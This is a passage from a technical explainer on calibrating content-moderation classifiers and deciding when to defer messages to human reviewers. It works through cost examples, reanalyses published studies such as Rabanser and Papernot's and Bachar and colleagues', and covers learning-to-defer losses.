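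Training labels can also cause miscalibration. Some platforms use a language model only to label data, then train a small, cheap classifier on those labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did this for hate speech on TikTok. When people labelled the training data, 2–14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11–30% with labels from one language model and 21–39% with labels from another. The share was higher even for machine-labelled classifiers that made fewer errors in total, so a platform that looked only at accuracy could switch to machine labels and not notice that a larger share of its mistakes was bypassing review.

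#### What reasoning and further training do

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can raise accuracy but makes the token probability of the answer less useful. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, explains that the reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model writes its label. The token probability then measures how well the label fits the reasoning, and it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. It doesn't measure the uncertainty over which line of reasoning the model happened to follow, which is where all the doubt lies.

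To recover that doubt, Liu and colleagues sample several lines of reasoning and average the probabilities:

P(label | message) = average over reasoning r of P(label | r, message).

If four sampled answers give harassment probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.03, the average is 0.75 and the message goes to a person. Any one of those answers would have led to an automatic decision. The researchers measured recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations a model catches when its cut-off is set so that 90% of its flags are correct. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, averaging four samples raised this recall by 0.05 compared with a single answer generated without randomness. One random sample had already raised it by 0.03, so averaging added only 0.02.

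A change that took fewer resources helped much more on another task, raising recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The model gave a first verdict, answered some narrower questions about the evidence and then gave a final verdict. Recall at 90% precision measures how well the scores separate violations from the rest, not whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation, so the platform would still have to calibrate the scores.

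Hu's results don't necessarily contradict Meta's, because higher accuracy alone reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. A model that is certain of everything, for example, has an ECE equal to its error rate. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, had an ECE of 0.109 on token probabilities, compared with 0.368 for the original, but it was also right 82% of the time, compared with 54%. Its lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

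The type of training also affects how reliable a model's confidence is, at least in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and on-policy distillation (learning from a stronger model's feedback on one's own attempts). Distillation gave the most useful confidence before the model started reasoning, but late in the reasoning, higher confidence could mean a lower chance of being right. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for complete solutions. A platform that switches to a differently trained model should therefore expect its old confidence correction to fail, even if accuracy stays the same.

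Developers can train for calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem before reasoning, and the chance that its answer is right afterwards. On one set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method. The second estimate is the relevant one for deferral, although developers could save money by using the first to send hopeless cases to a person before the model works on them.

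Such training carries over only partly to new kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned models for calibration, then measured the ECE of a score that combined agreement between samples with the models' stated confidence. On questions like those in training, the ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097. On unfamiliar ones it fell from 0.305 to 0.182, still higher than the 0.176 on familiar questions before training. Judging harassment under a platform's own rule is likely to be an unfamiliar kind of question, so the supplier's calibration figures can't replace a few hundred local labels near the threshold, or new ones when the rule changes.

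## Testing whether the right cases reach review

A few hundred labels near the threshold can confirm that the classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, but not whether it is less confident on the messages it gets wrong. For example, the first section described a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every message a confidence of 0.88, so it sends all 10,000 to review and costs $20,000 a day.

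Another classifier can have the same accuracy, be just as well calibrated and cost a quarter as much. Suppose it gives 7,600 messages a confidence of 1 and gets them all right, and gives the other 2,400 a confidence of 0.50 and gets half of them right. It also makes 1,200 errors. At a threshold of 0.90, only the 2,400 uncertain messages go to people, and the daily cost is $4,800.

With two classes, these are the two extremes, so every calibrated classifier with 88% accuracy costs between $4,800 and $20,000 a day at the platform's prices. A calibration check doesn't show where in that range a classifier falls. The simulated classifier from the earlier sections costs $15,900 a day, which is nearer the top.

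### The gap to a perfect ordering

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, the ideal one can decide that share without error. At any higher coverage φ, it has to accept some wrong predictions, and its accuracy falls to a/φ. The gap is the difference between the ideal accuracy and the real accuracy at the same coverage.

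On the simulated day, a threshold of 0.90 gives a coverage of 49%, and the classifier is right on 94.2% of the messages it decides. A perfect ordering would give no errors at that coverage, so the gap is 5.8 points. We shouldn't expect any real system to close this gap completely. With two labels, a system that could identify its wrong predictions with certainty could correct them by swapping the labels, so it wouldn't need a reviewer.

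Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise is uncertainty that no classifier can remove. "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" may be cruelty or a joke between friends, and the words alone don't settle it.
- Approximation error arises when the classifier is too simple for the task and gets messages wrong that a better one would get right.
- Ranking error arises when the confidences are in the wrong order, so the system decides some messages that are riskier than ones it defers.
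- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
- Imperfect training and changes in the traffic since the test make up the rest.

Ranking error is the one that matters most for deferral. Let η(x) be the true chance that the classifier's prediction for message x is right. The ranking error at coverage φ is

(average η over the share φ with the highest η) − (average η over the share φ that the system decides).

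If the system would be right on 96% of the safest half of the messages but is right on 94% of the half it decides, the ranking error is 2 points. On 5,000 messages, that is 100 avoidable errors, or $2,000 a day. The simulated day has no ranking error because the simulation treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones. Its whole gap of 5.8 points is Bayes noise, which only more information, such as the rest of the conversation, could reduce.

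The paper's five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, not to the gap itself, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. In the two-class case, the formula for approximation error also doesn't match its description. It takes the difference between the chance that the prediction is right and the probability of class 1 (here, harassment). If a message has a 2% probability of harassment and the classifier correctly labels it harmless, the formula still gives an error of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The experiments don't depend on this formula because they measure the total gap.

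#### What the experiments measured

Rabanser and Papernot average the gap over all coverages to get the excess area under the risk–coverage curve. This excess area is 0 for a perfect ordering. They tested the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's open language model Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). They used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence.

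The bigger model had the smaller gap on both tests, which the paper attributes to its greater capacity. But the excess area also depends heavily on accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer to rank wrongly. If the cases were ranked at random, the excess area would be −a · ln a, where a is the accuracy. The last two columns of the table use this formula and are not in the paper.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area for a random order | Ratio |
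|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The ratio hardly changes, so the bigger model made fewer errors but was no better at giving them low confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot sorted MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on them. The 4B model's excess area was 0.018 on the quarter they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, close to 0.37, the most that a random order can produce at any accuracy. They attribute this to Bayes noise. However, their sorting method may have put some questions in the noisy group simply because models tend to get them wrong.

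Their image experiments produced the same pattern with different causes. Larger networks came closer to the perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The gap widened on images that human labellers disagreed about, on images with artificial blur, noise or fog, and on tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. In the last two cases, high confidence no longer indicated that an image was easy.

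### Why a correction may leave the order unchanged

Temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks that Rabanser and Papernot tested on CIFAR-100, but left the gap largely as it was. With two classes, it can't do anything else. If Δ is the difference between the two raw scores, the top-label confidence after scaling is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

For every temperature T, a larger Δ gives a higher confidence. At T = 1, the confidence is 0.96 for "See you at practice tonight" (Δ = 3.18) and 0.83 for "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" (Δ = 1.6). At T = 2, these fall to 0.83 and 0.69. If reviewers have time for half the messages, they read the same half at either temperature.

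At a fixed threshold, temperature scaling still changes how many messages go to review, and so what the platform pays. This moves the classifier to a different point on the risk–coverage curve, but the curve itself depends on how the classifier ranks cases by confidence.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which cases have the highest confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1, the first case has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3, the second case has the higher confidence, 0.428 against 0.411, because a high temperature raises the probabilities of classes that score well below the top one, and the first case has two of them.

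This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Galil and colleagues (2023) studied 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make abstention worse. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect depends on the type of correction and on whether it changes the ranking. In his thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser wrote that monotone correction, which never reverses the order of two cases, cannot reduce the gap. In their paper, he and Papernot wrote more cautiously that it has a "limited impact".

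They also argue that temperature scaling reorders almost no cases, but their reasoning doesn't establish this. It shows that any pair swaps places only at isolated temperatures. A swapped pair stays swapped until the next such temperature, so a move from T = 1 to T = 3 could reorder many pairs.

Other corrections change the ranking even with two classes, if they treat the two predicted labels differently. In the last section's example, "harassment" and "not harassment" predictions were tied at 0.92, and Platt scaling improved the ranking by moving them to 0.80 and 0.96.

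Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning because it erases the order of cases within each bin. They cite Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that binning consistently made the ranking worse. If a platform uses a fixed threshold and narrow bins, binning should do little harm, since either all or none of the cases in a bin go to review. If the number of reviews is fixed, ties within a bin matter more, but the platform can break them using the original confidence.

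Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most in the CIFAR-100 experiments. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain training labels as it goes, reduced it slightly. Both methods can change the order of cases because they use information that a single network's final scores don't contain.

### Cases that share a confidence

Ordering cases by confidence can also be too coarse. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 messages a confidence of 0.92 and is right about 920 of them. The 1,000 messages consist of 600 plain insults, on which it is right 98% of the time, and 400 sarcastic messages, on which it is right 83% of the time. Because every message has the same confidence, no threshold can send the sarcastic messages to review without also sending the plain insults.

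| Policy for the 1,000 messages | Wrong decisions | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide all | 80 | 0 | $1,600 |
| Review all | 0 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Decide the insults, review the sarcasm | 12 | 400 | $1,040 |

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies the grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same confidence have different true probabilities. It points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can report confidences far from the true probabilities of individual cases.

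For squared error, the loss has three parts. Let s be the confidence, q the true chance that the prediction is right, and a the average of q among cases with confidence s. The expected squared error is the average of

(s − a)² + (q − a)² + q(1 − q).

The terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that remains even if q is known. For the 1,000 messages, s and a are both 0.92, so the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054.

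Although that looks negligible, a platform could save $560 on these messages by separating the two kinds. As with calibration error, the harm depends on the price of a review. At $2 a review, the grouping costs $0.56 a message, but averaged over all review prices from $0 to $20, it costs only about $0.05 (½ × 0.0054 × $20).

The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes q for a single message. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed an estimator and found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, especially when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies their method to language models by splitting answers with the same confidence into subgroups and comparing their error rates. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss because each subgroup can still mix easy and hard cases.

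A platform can do the same with language, topic or message length, but measured accuracy will differ between small subgroups by chance. If two subgroups have 50 messages each and the same true accuracy of 92%, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about 5 points.

Developers can train a second model to predict the classifier's errors, so they don't have to guess which subgroups matter. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to do this from the internal features of an image classifier. It gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but clearly beat the ordinary softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, even after temperature scaling, so miscalibration can't be the whole explanation. It couldn't improve much on the ensemble of five networks, even on the car photographs, where every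 other method left room for improvement.

### Plotting cost against coverage

The most direct test is to calculate what each threshold would have cost. The platform draws a random sample from all its traffic, not just the review queue, and has people label it. The developers then rank the sampled messages by the classifier's confidence. For each possible threshold, they add up $20 for every error above it and $2 for every message below it.

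The table does this for the simulated day, next to a random and a perfect ordering of the same predictions. (The simulated classifier makes 1,176 errors on 10,000 messages, so automating everything costs $23,500 here.)

| Coverage | Simulated classifier | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (automate everything) | $23,500 | $23,500 | $23,500 |
| 86% | $19,100 | $23,000 | $2,800 |
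| 72% | $17,000 | $22,500 | $5,700 |
| 49% | $15,900 | $21,700 | $10,300 |
| 19% | $17,400 | $20,700 | $16,200 |
| 0% (review everything) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The ends of the curve, where every case is automated or every case is reviewed, don't depend on the ordering. A confidence score is useful only if the curve dips below both ends, and with a random order it never does. Comparing a new score only with another score can hide that neither is useful, because both may have a higher loss than automating or reviewing everything.

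A sample of 1,000 messages is enough to answer the main question. At a threshold of 0.90, the estimated daily cost has a standard error of about $1,000, so a saving of $4,100 over reviewing everything would be too large to put down to sampling error. The developers should choose the threshold on one sample and measure its cost on another. If they use the same sample for both, the chosen threshold will look good partly by chance, and they will underestimate its cost.

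They should also check that accuracy rises with the threshold. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this holds if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is above the band. The ten messages in the first section contain an inversion zone between 0.80 and 0.90, but with so few messages it could easily be chance.

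The theorem is little more than a fact about weighted averages, but Doku's experiments show when the problem occurs. In film recommendations, he used the number of past ratings as a confidence score. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, accuracy fell at three of the steps where it should have risen, as many as with random abstention. Scores based on how recent the ratings were, or on disagreement between models, reduced this to one or two. Old ratings, even a large number of them, are a poor guide to what someone wants to watch now.

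#### Single-number summaries

Papers usually summarize the curve with one number, most commonly AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't measure how many errors there are. The simulated classifier has an AUROC of 0.70. A classifier that is right 98% of the time but whose confidence is unrelated to its errors has an AUROC of only 0.5, yet automating all of its decisions would cost $4,000 a day, about a quarter of $15,900.

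The area under the accuracy–coverage curve has the opposite bias. Rabanser and Papernot, citing earlier work, explain that it favours models that are already accurate without deferral. The excess area was meant to correct this, but it still depends on accuracy, as the Gemma results show. Traub and colleagues (2024) proposed a further measure that gives less weight to low coverages. All of these measures average over coverages that a particular platform will never use. They are useful to researchers who don't know the prices, but a platform that knows them needs only the lowest point of its cost curve.

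#### The same test for each subgroup

A curve for all traffic can look good while the system loses money on part of it. In this invented example, the classifier is weaker on languages other than English but not less confident:

| | English | Other languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Decided at a threshold of 0.90 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 6,200 |
| Wrong decisions | 150 | 180 | 330 |
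| Selective risk | 3% | 15% | 5.3% |
| Cost at a threshold of 0.90 | $9,000 | $5,200 | $14,200 |
| Cost of reviewing everything | $16,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Overall, the threshold saves $5,800 a day compared with reviewing everything, but for the other languages it costs $1,200 more. Users who write in those languages are also five times as likely to get a wrong automatic decision. The platform should review all messages in those languages until it finds a higher threshold that works for them.

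Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for not serving certain people. They also cite Jones and colleagues (2021), who found that selective classification can magnify disparities between groups, and they recommend reporting the gap separately for each group. This requires enough messages from each group. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 200 in other languages, so the platform should label extra messages from smaller groups.

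### A second model for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried the second-model approach on content moderation. A language model judges whether an item violates a policy and answers with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "inconclusive because evidence is missing" and "inconclusive because the definition doesn't cover this case". A second model then estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the system sends the item to a person if the estimate is too low.

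The second model is a simple linear one (ridge regression) with three kinds of input:

- measures of how the probability is spread over the possible answer tokens, such as the lead of the top token over the next one
- the confidence that the language model states, from 0 to 100
- flags for the two "inconclusive" answers

Bachar and colleagues tried adding signals from written-out reasoning but left them out of the results because asking for reasoning inflated the model's confidence.

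The flag for an unclear definition could also help identify where the policy needs amending. A senior reviewer can decide an ambiguous message, but if the policy doesn't say whether coordinated mockery counts as harassment, a ruling on one message leaves the next just as unclear until somebody amends the policy. Removing the two flags from the second model raised costs, most visibly for two small Gemini models. This shows that the flags help to predict errors, but Bachar and colleagues didn't test whether the flagged cases were gaps in the policy.

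They used two data sets. The first contains 1,680 English texts from OpenAI with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They treated each pair of text and label as one item, which gave about 3,500 items for training and 900 for testing. The second contains 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with about 800 for training and 300 for testing. They tested nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all now several generations old, but only seven gave results on the texts. For comparison, they set thresholds on three simple scores: the top token probability, its lead over the next token, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

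The second model ranked errors better on the texts for all seven language models, raising AUROC from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o-mini but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On the videos, AUROC rose for three of the nine models and fell for the other six, most sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 0.752 to 0.683. The second model had only about 800 training examples, probably too few to learn much that the simple scores didn't already contain.

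The reported savings are much larger. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the cost fell from $132 with the best simple score to $38. Trusting every answer cost $127.

### Counting the costs again

The $38 depends on an unusual formula. Let M be the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues calculate

M × (missed errors) + (R − M) × (caught errors) + R × (unnecessary reviews).

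The formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Catching an error lowers the cost by M because the error is no longer missed, and by M again through the credit for caught errors. They describe the result as the cost relative to always trusting the language model, but a missed error costs M under both policies, so a relative cost should leave out missed errors. An absolute cost should include missed errors and leave out the credit.

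The plain count is

M × (missed errors) + R × (all reviews).

The paper gives enough figures to calculate it for GPT-4o-mini, but does not do so. The calculation below assumes that Bachar and colleagues applied their formula as printed, that a review costs exactly 0.64 times as much as an error (they give the ratio as approximate) and that reviewers correct every error they see.

1. Trusting every answer costs $127 and leaves 150 errors, so M = $127 / 150 = $0.847 and R = 0.64 × $0.847 = $0.542.
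2. The system sends 148 items to review, which costs 148 × $0.542 = $80.20.
3. If k of these items are errors, the published formula gives $127 + $80.20 − 2 × $0.847 × k. Setting this equal to $38 gives k ≈ 100.
4. The system therefore catches 100 errors, misses 50 and orders 48 unnecessary reviews.
5. The plain cost is 50 × $0.847 + $80.20, or about $122.50.

The paper's reported accuracy scores for this system imply about 105 caught errors instead of 100, which would lower the plain cost to about $118. The second model still saves money, but between 4% and 7% of the $127, not 70%.

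The same steps give the plain costs for the other models. The last column shows the one with the lowest plain cost among the three simple scores.

| Language model | Reviews | Errors caught, of 150 | Published cost | Plain cost | Plain cost, best simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 148 | 100 | $38 | $123 | $219 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | 93 | $51 | $130 | $174 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 212 | 116 | $45 | $143 | $168 |
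| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | 102 | $77 | $164 | $210 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | 103 | $41 | $128 | $168 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 238 | 110 | $69 | $162 | $192 |
| Qwen3-14B | 205 | 108 | $56 | $147 | $135 |

Always trusting the language model costs $127 in every row, and reviewing all of the roughly 900 items costs about $488. Only GPT-4o-mini comes out below $127. For Qwen3-14B, the simple scores are cheaper than the second model, which reverses the published result. On the videos, always trusting costs $42, and none of the nine models comes out below that.

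A perfect selector, which sends exactly the 150 errors to review, would cost $81, but the published formula gives about −$46. That is the correct *change* in cost from always trusting the classifier, because a perfect selector misses no errors, so the extra term is zero. For every other selector, the formula mixes a change in cost with a total cost.

The mistake also affects the threshold, because Bachar and colleagues chose the one that minimised the same formula. When each caught error is counted once, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above R/M, or 0.64. Counting each caught error twice halves this to 0.32, so the systems in the table send too many cases to review, and a corrected threshold would lower some of the plain costs.

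It would also show that human review has almost no role at these prices, because 0.64 is above the two-class limit of 0.5 from the section on costs. Bachar and colleagues based their error cost on the customers a company loses through undetected mistakes. That cost may be reasonable for an individual advertisement, but it is low for a threat.

They report that other cost ratios don't change the ranking of the methods, but their figures for this don't fit the formula. Under the formula, relative cost rises in a straight line with the ratio, but the figures for GPT-4o-mini fall from 78 at a ratio of 0.4 to 38 at 0.64, then rise to 178 at 0.9.

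The second model looks much better at the messaging platform's prices of $20 for an error and $2 for a review. Applied to the reconstructed counts for GPT-4o-mini and 900 items, they give:

| Policy | Missed errors | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 150 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 900 | $1,800 |
| Best simple score | 47 | 331 | $1,602 |
| Second model | 50 | 148 | $1,296 |

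The second model catches nearly as many errors as the simple score with fewer than half the reviews, so its ordering of cases is valuable when errors carry a high penalty. New thresholds chosen for these penalties would lower the loss for both scores.

The platform couldn't assume that the GPT-4o-mini result would hold for its own traffic. Bachar and colleagues removed some correct answers from the data to make errors more common, and fixed the number of errors in the test set at 150, about one item in six. If errors were half as common in real traffic, the same threshold would catch half as many for nearly the same number of unnecessary reviews. For GPT-4o, the second model has almost the same AUROC as the simple scores, but it sends 151 items to review, compared with 275 for the top token probability. Most of that reduction probably comes from a different threshold, which the platform could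 set on the token probability without training a second model.

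## Allowing for the reviewer's errors and knowledge

The costs so far do not include reviewers' mistakes. Each message a reviewer mislabels costs the platform $20, the same as a wrong automatic decision.

### The threshold with an imperfect reviewer

Suppose reviewers get a share e of the deferred messages wrong. A deferral then costs $2 for the review plus, on average, e × $20 for the reviewer's mistakes. As a fraction of the cost of an error, that is c + e. An automatic decision still costs 1 − p, so the system should decide when

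p ≥ 1 − c − e.

With c = 0.10, the threshold drops to 0.85 if reviewers err 5% of the time and to 0.70 if they err 20% of the time. If they err more than 40% of the time, the threshold falls below 0.5, and a platform with two labels shouldn't use reviewers at all.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that a constant reviewer error only adds a fixed amount to the cost of a deferral. The table applies this to the simulated day of 10,000 messages, on which automating everything costs $23,500.

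| Reviewer error e | Best threshold | Reviews | Cost at the best threshold | Cost if the threshold stays at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5,147 | $15,900 | $15,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2,839 | $19,800 | $21,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 261 | $23,300 | $36,500 |

Reviewers who err 20% of the time save a platform only about $250 a day, even if it makes the best use of them. If the platform assumes they are perfect and keeps its threshold at 0.90, it pays $13,000 a day more than it would with no reviewers.

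### Measuring errors on the cases that reach review

The error rate in the formula is the moderators' error rate on deferred messages. Testing moderators on a random sample of traffic measures their error rate on all messages, which is often lower because messages that confuse a classifier often confuse people too. Suppose moderators misjudge 2% of the messages the classifier would decide and 8% of those it would defer. A test with equal numbers of both gives an error rate of 5% and a threshold of 0.85, when the right threshold is 0.82. Moderators may also do better on deferred messages than on the rest, for example if the classifier struggles with sarcasm that any moderator recognises. Only a test on deferred messages can show which is the case.

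The reviewer's error rate also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82 removes the easier messages from the queue, so the average error rate on the rest probably goes up. To set the threshold, the platform needs the reviewer's error rate on messages close to it, where it is unclear whether the classifier should decide or defer.

If a second moderator reads some of the same messages, the rate at which the two disagree is not the error rate e. Two moderators who each err 8% of the time, independently, disagree on 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, of messages. If both misread the rule in the same way, they agree and the comparison misses the error. It is therefore better to check a moderator's decisions against those of a panel or a senior reviewer. With 400 messages and an error rate of 8%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.4 percentage points, which corresponds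 to $0.27 a message.

### When the reviewer is better at some cases than others

Suppose two messages both have a confidence of 0.83, so an automatic decision on either costs $3.40 on average. One is in English, which the reviewers misjudge 2% of the time, so a review costs $2 + $0.40 = $2.40. The other is in a dialect few of them know, which they misjudge 15% of the time, so a review costs $2 + $3 = $5. The platform should review the first and let the classifier decide the second. A threshold on confidence alone can't separate them, because both have the same confidence.

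A single threshold can fail even when the reviewer's error depends only on the confidence, as in this invented example:

| Confidence | Cost of deciding | Reviewer error | Cost of reviewing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $1.00 | 1% | $2.20 | decide |
| 0.85 | $3.00 | 3% | $2.60 | review |
| 0.70 | $6.00 | 12% | $4.40 | review |
| 0.55 | $9.00 | 38% | $9.60 | decide |

The reviewer, like the classifier, does little better than chance on the messages the classifier is least sure about, so reviewing them is a waste. The right policy is to send the reviewer messages in the middle range of the classifier's confidence.

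In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and would normally pass them to a doctor, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them. The model should then make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

People's accuracy varies by class in CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reports that an average annotator is right about 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. If those rates also held for the deferred images in each predicted class, the review threshold at c = 0.10 would be 0.81 for cats and about 0.88 for horses.

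### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues named the general approach "learning to defer". The system estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right about each case, as well as how likely the classifier is. Let a(x) be the probability that the reviewer labels message x correctly and p(x) the probability of its likeliest label. If reviews are free, the optimal rule defers when a(x) is greater than p(x). If they cost c, it defers when

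a(x) − c > p(x).

With a constant accuracy of 1 − e, this is the threshold from the start of the section.

Training requires each message's text, its correct label y and the reviewer's decision m. The label and the decision must come from different people. Many platforms record the reviewer's decision as the correct label, so m and y match in every row, and a model trained on those records will estimate the reviewers' error rate as zero.

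Mozannar and Sontag's loss for this problem is

−log s_y − [m = y] · log s_defer,

where s_y is the softmax output for the correct label, s_defer is the output for an additional "defer" class, and the bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. (The extra-class loss with a fixed review cost has 1 − c in place of the bracket.) At the exact minimum, the output for each label k is p_k/(1 + a) and the output for "defer" is a/(1 + a). If the top label has a probability of 0.83 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the two outputs are 0.426 and 0.487, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the loss is consistent.

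#### Joint training against two separate models

A simpler method trains the classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compares the classifier's probability of being right with the reviewer's. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then can't specialise in the cases that people find hard, which matters most for simple models. In 200 simulations with linear models, their joint method was on average 6.4 points more accurate than the two separate models. It achieved this only with an inconsistent version of the loss, which leaves out the classifier's term on cases the reviewer gets right. The consistent version did no better than the separate models.

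On real text, the difference between joint training and separate models was small. The experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and a simulated reviewer who knew the answer for 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of the others, and guessed the rest. The classifier alone was right 89.5% of the time. The whole system was right 92.9% of the time with joint training, 92.4% with separate models, and 93.2% with a rule that used the reviewer's true error rates. The half-point gap between joint training and separate models is about as large as the variation between runs. Joint training helped more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate models.

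Accuracy can be misleading here because it doesn't include the cost of reviews. With the CIFAR-10H annotators, joint training was right on 96.3% of images and sent 48% to people, while the separate models were right on 95.1% and sent 21%. At $20 an error and $2 a review, 10,000 images would cost about $17,100 with joint training and $13,900 with separate models, so a platform shouldn't choose between published methods by their accuracy. Neither method included a review cost in training, so these figures don't show which would be cheaper if both did.

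On the tweets, adding a reviewer could also make the decisions less fair. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 0.226 higher than other harmless tweets. This gap was 0.449 for the system built from separate models when the simulated reviewer was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 0.03. With a reviewer who was worse on the *other* tweets, the gap fell to 0.151. A platform therefore has to compare groups on the final decisions, including those made by reviewers.

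### Why the estimate of human accuracy can exceed 1

To subtract a review cost, or to tell moderators how reliable they are on a kind of message, the platform needs the value of a(x). Solving s_defer = a/(1 + a) gives

a = s_defer / (1 − s_defer).

At the exact minimum, s_defer is at most 0.5, because a is at most 1. But a softmax output can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an output of 0.6 gives an estimated human accuracy of 150%. The formula also magnifies small errors. Its slope is about 4 near s_defer = 0.5, so an output that is 0.02 too high raises the estimate by about 0.08.

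Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these estimates down to 1 gave an ECE of 0.076, but implied that the expert was certain to be right on those images. Using s_defer itself as the estimate was far worse, with an ECE of 0.37 in a similar test.

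Such a system may still defer the right cases if reviews are free, because the decision then depends only on which output is larger. With a $2 review, the platform has to compare p with a − 0.10, and an estimate of 1.5 for a makes the review look worthwhile however confident the classifier is.

#### One-vs-all

To address this, Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with one-versus-all training, which includes a separate yes-or-no detector for whether the reviewer is right. If the detector's score is g, the estimated human accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is always between 0 and 1. The loss is still consistent. In the test with the 75% expert, the ECE fell from 0.076 to 0.030. Predicted error rates were also much closer to the true ones on skin-lesion images, where the simulated expert was also given patient data. System accuracy was at least comparable on lesions, galaxies and hate speech.

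#### Asymmetric softmax

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues that softmax does not cause the fault. It proves that the same fault arises in this family of losses whenever the underlying loss is symmetric, meaning that it treats "defer" as interchangeable with the other labels. The actual labels are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 1. The reviewer's accuracy is a separate probability, so a message can be 99% likely to be harassment while the reviewer is also 99% likely to classify it correctly.

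Their version applies softmax to the labels alone. If u is the score for "defer", the human accuracy is

e^u / (e^u + the sum of e^(score) over all labels except the top one).

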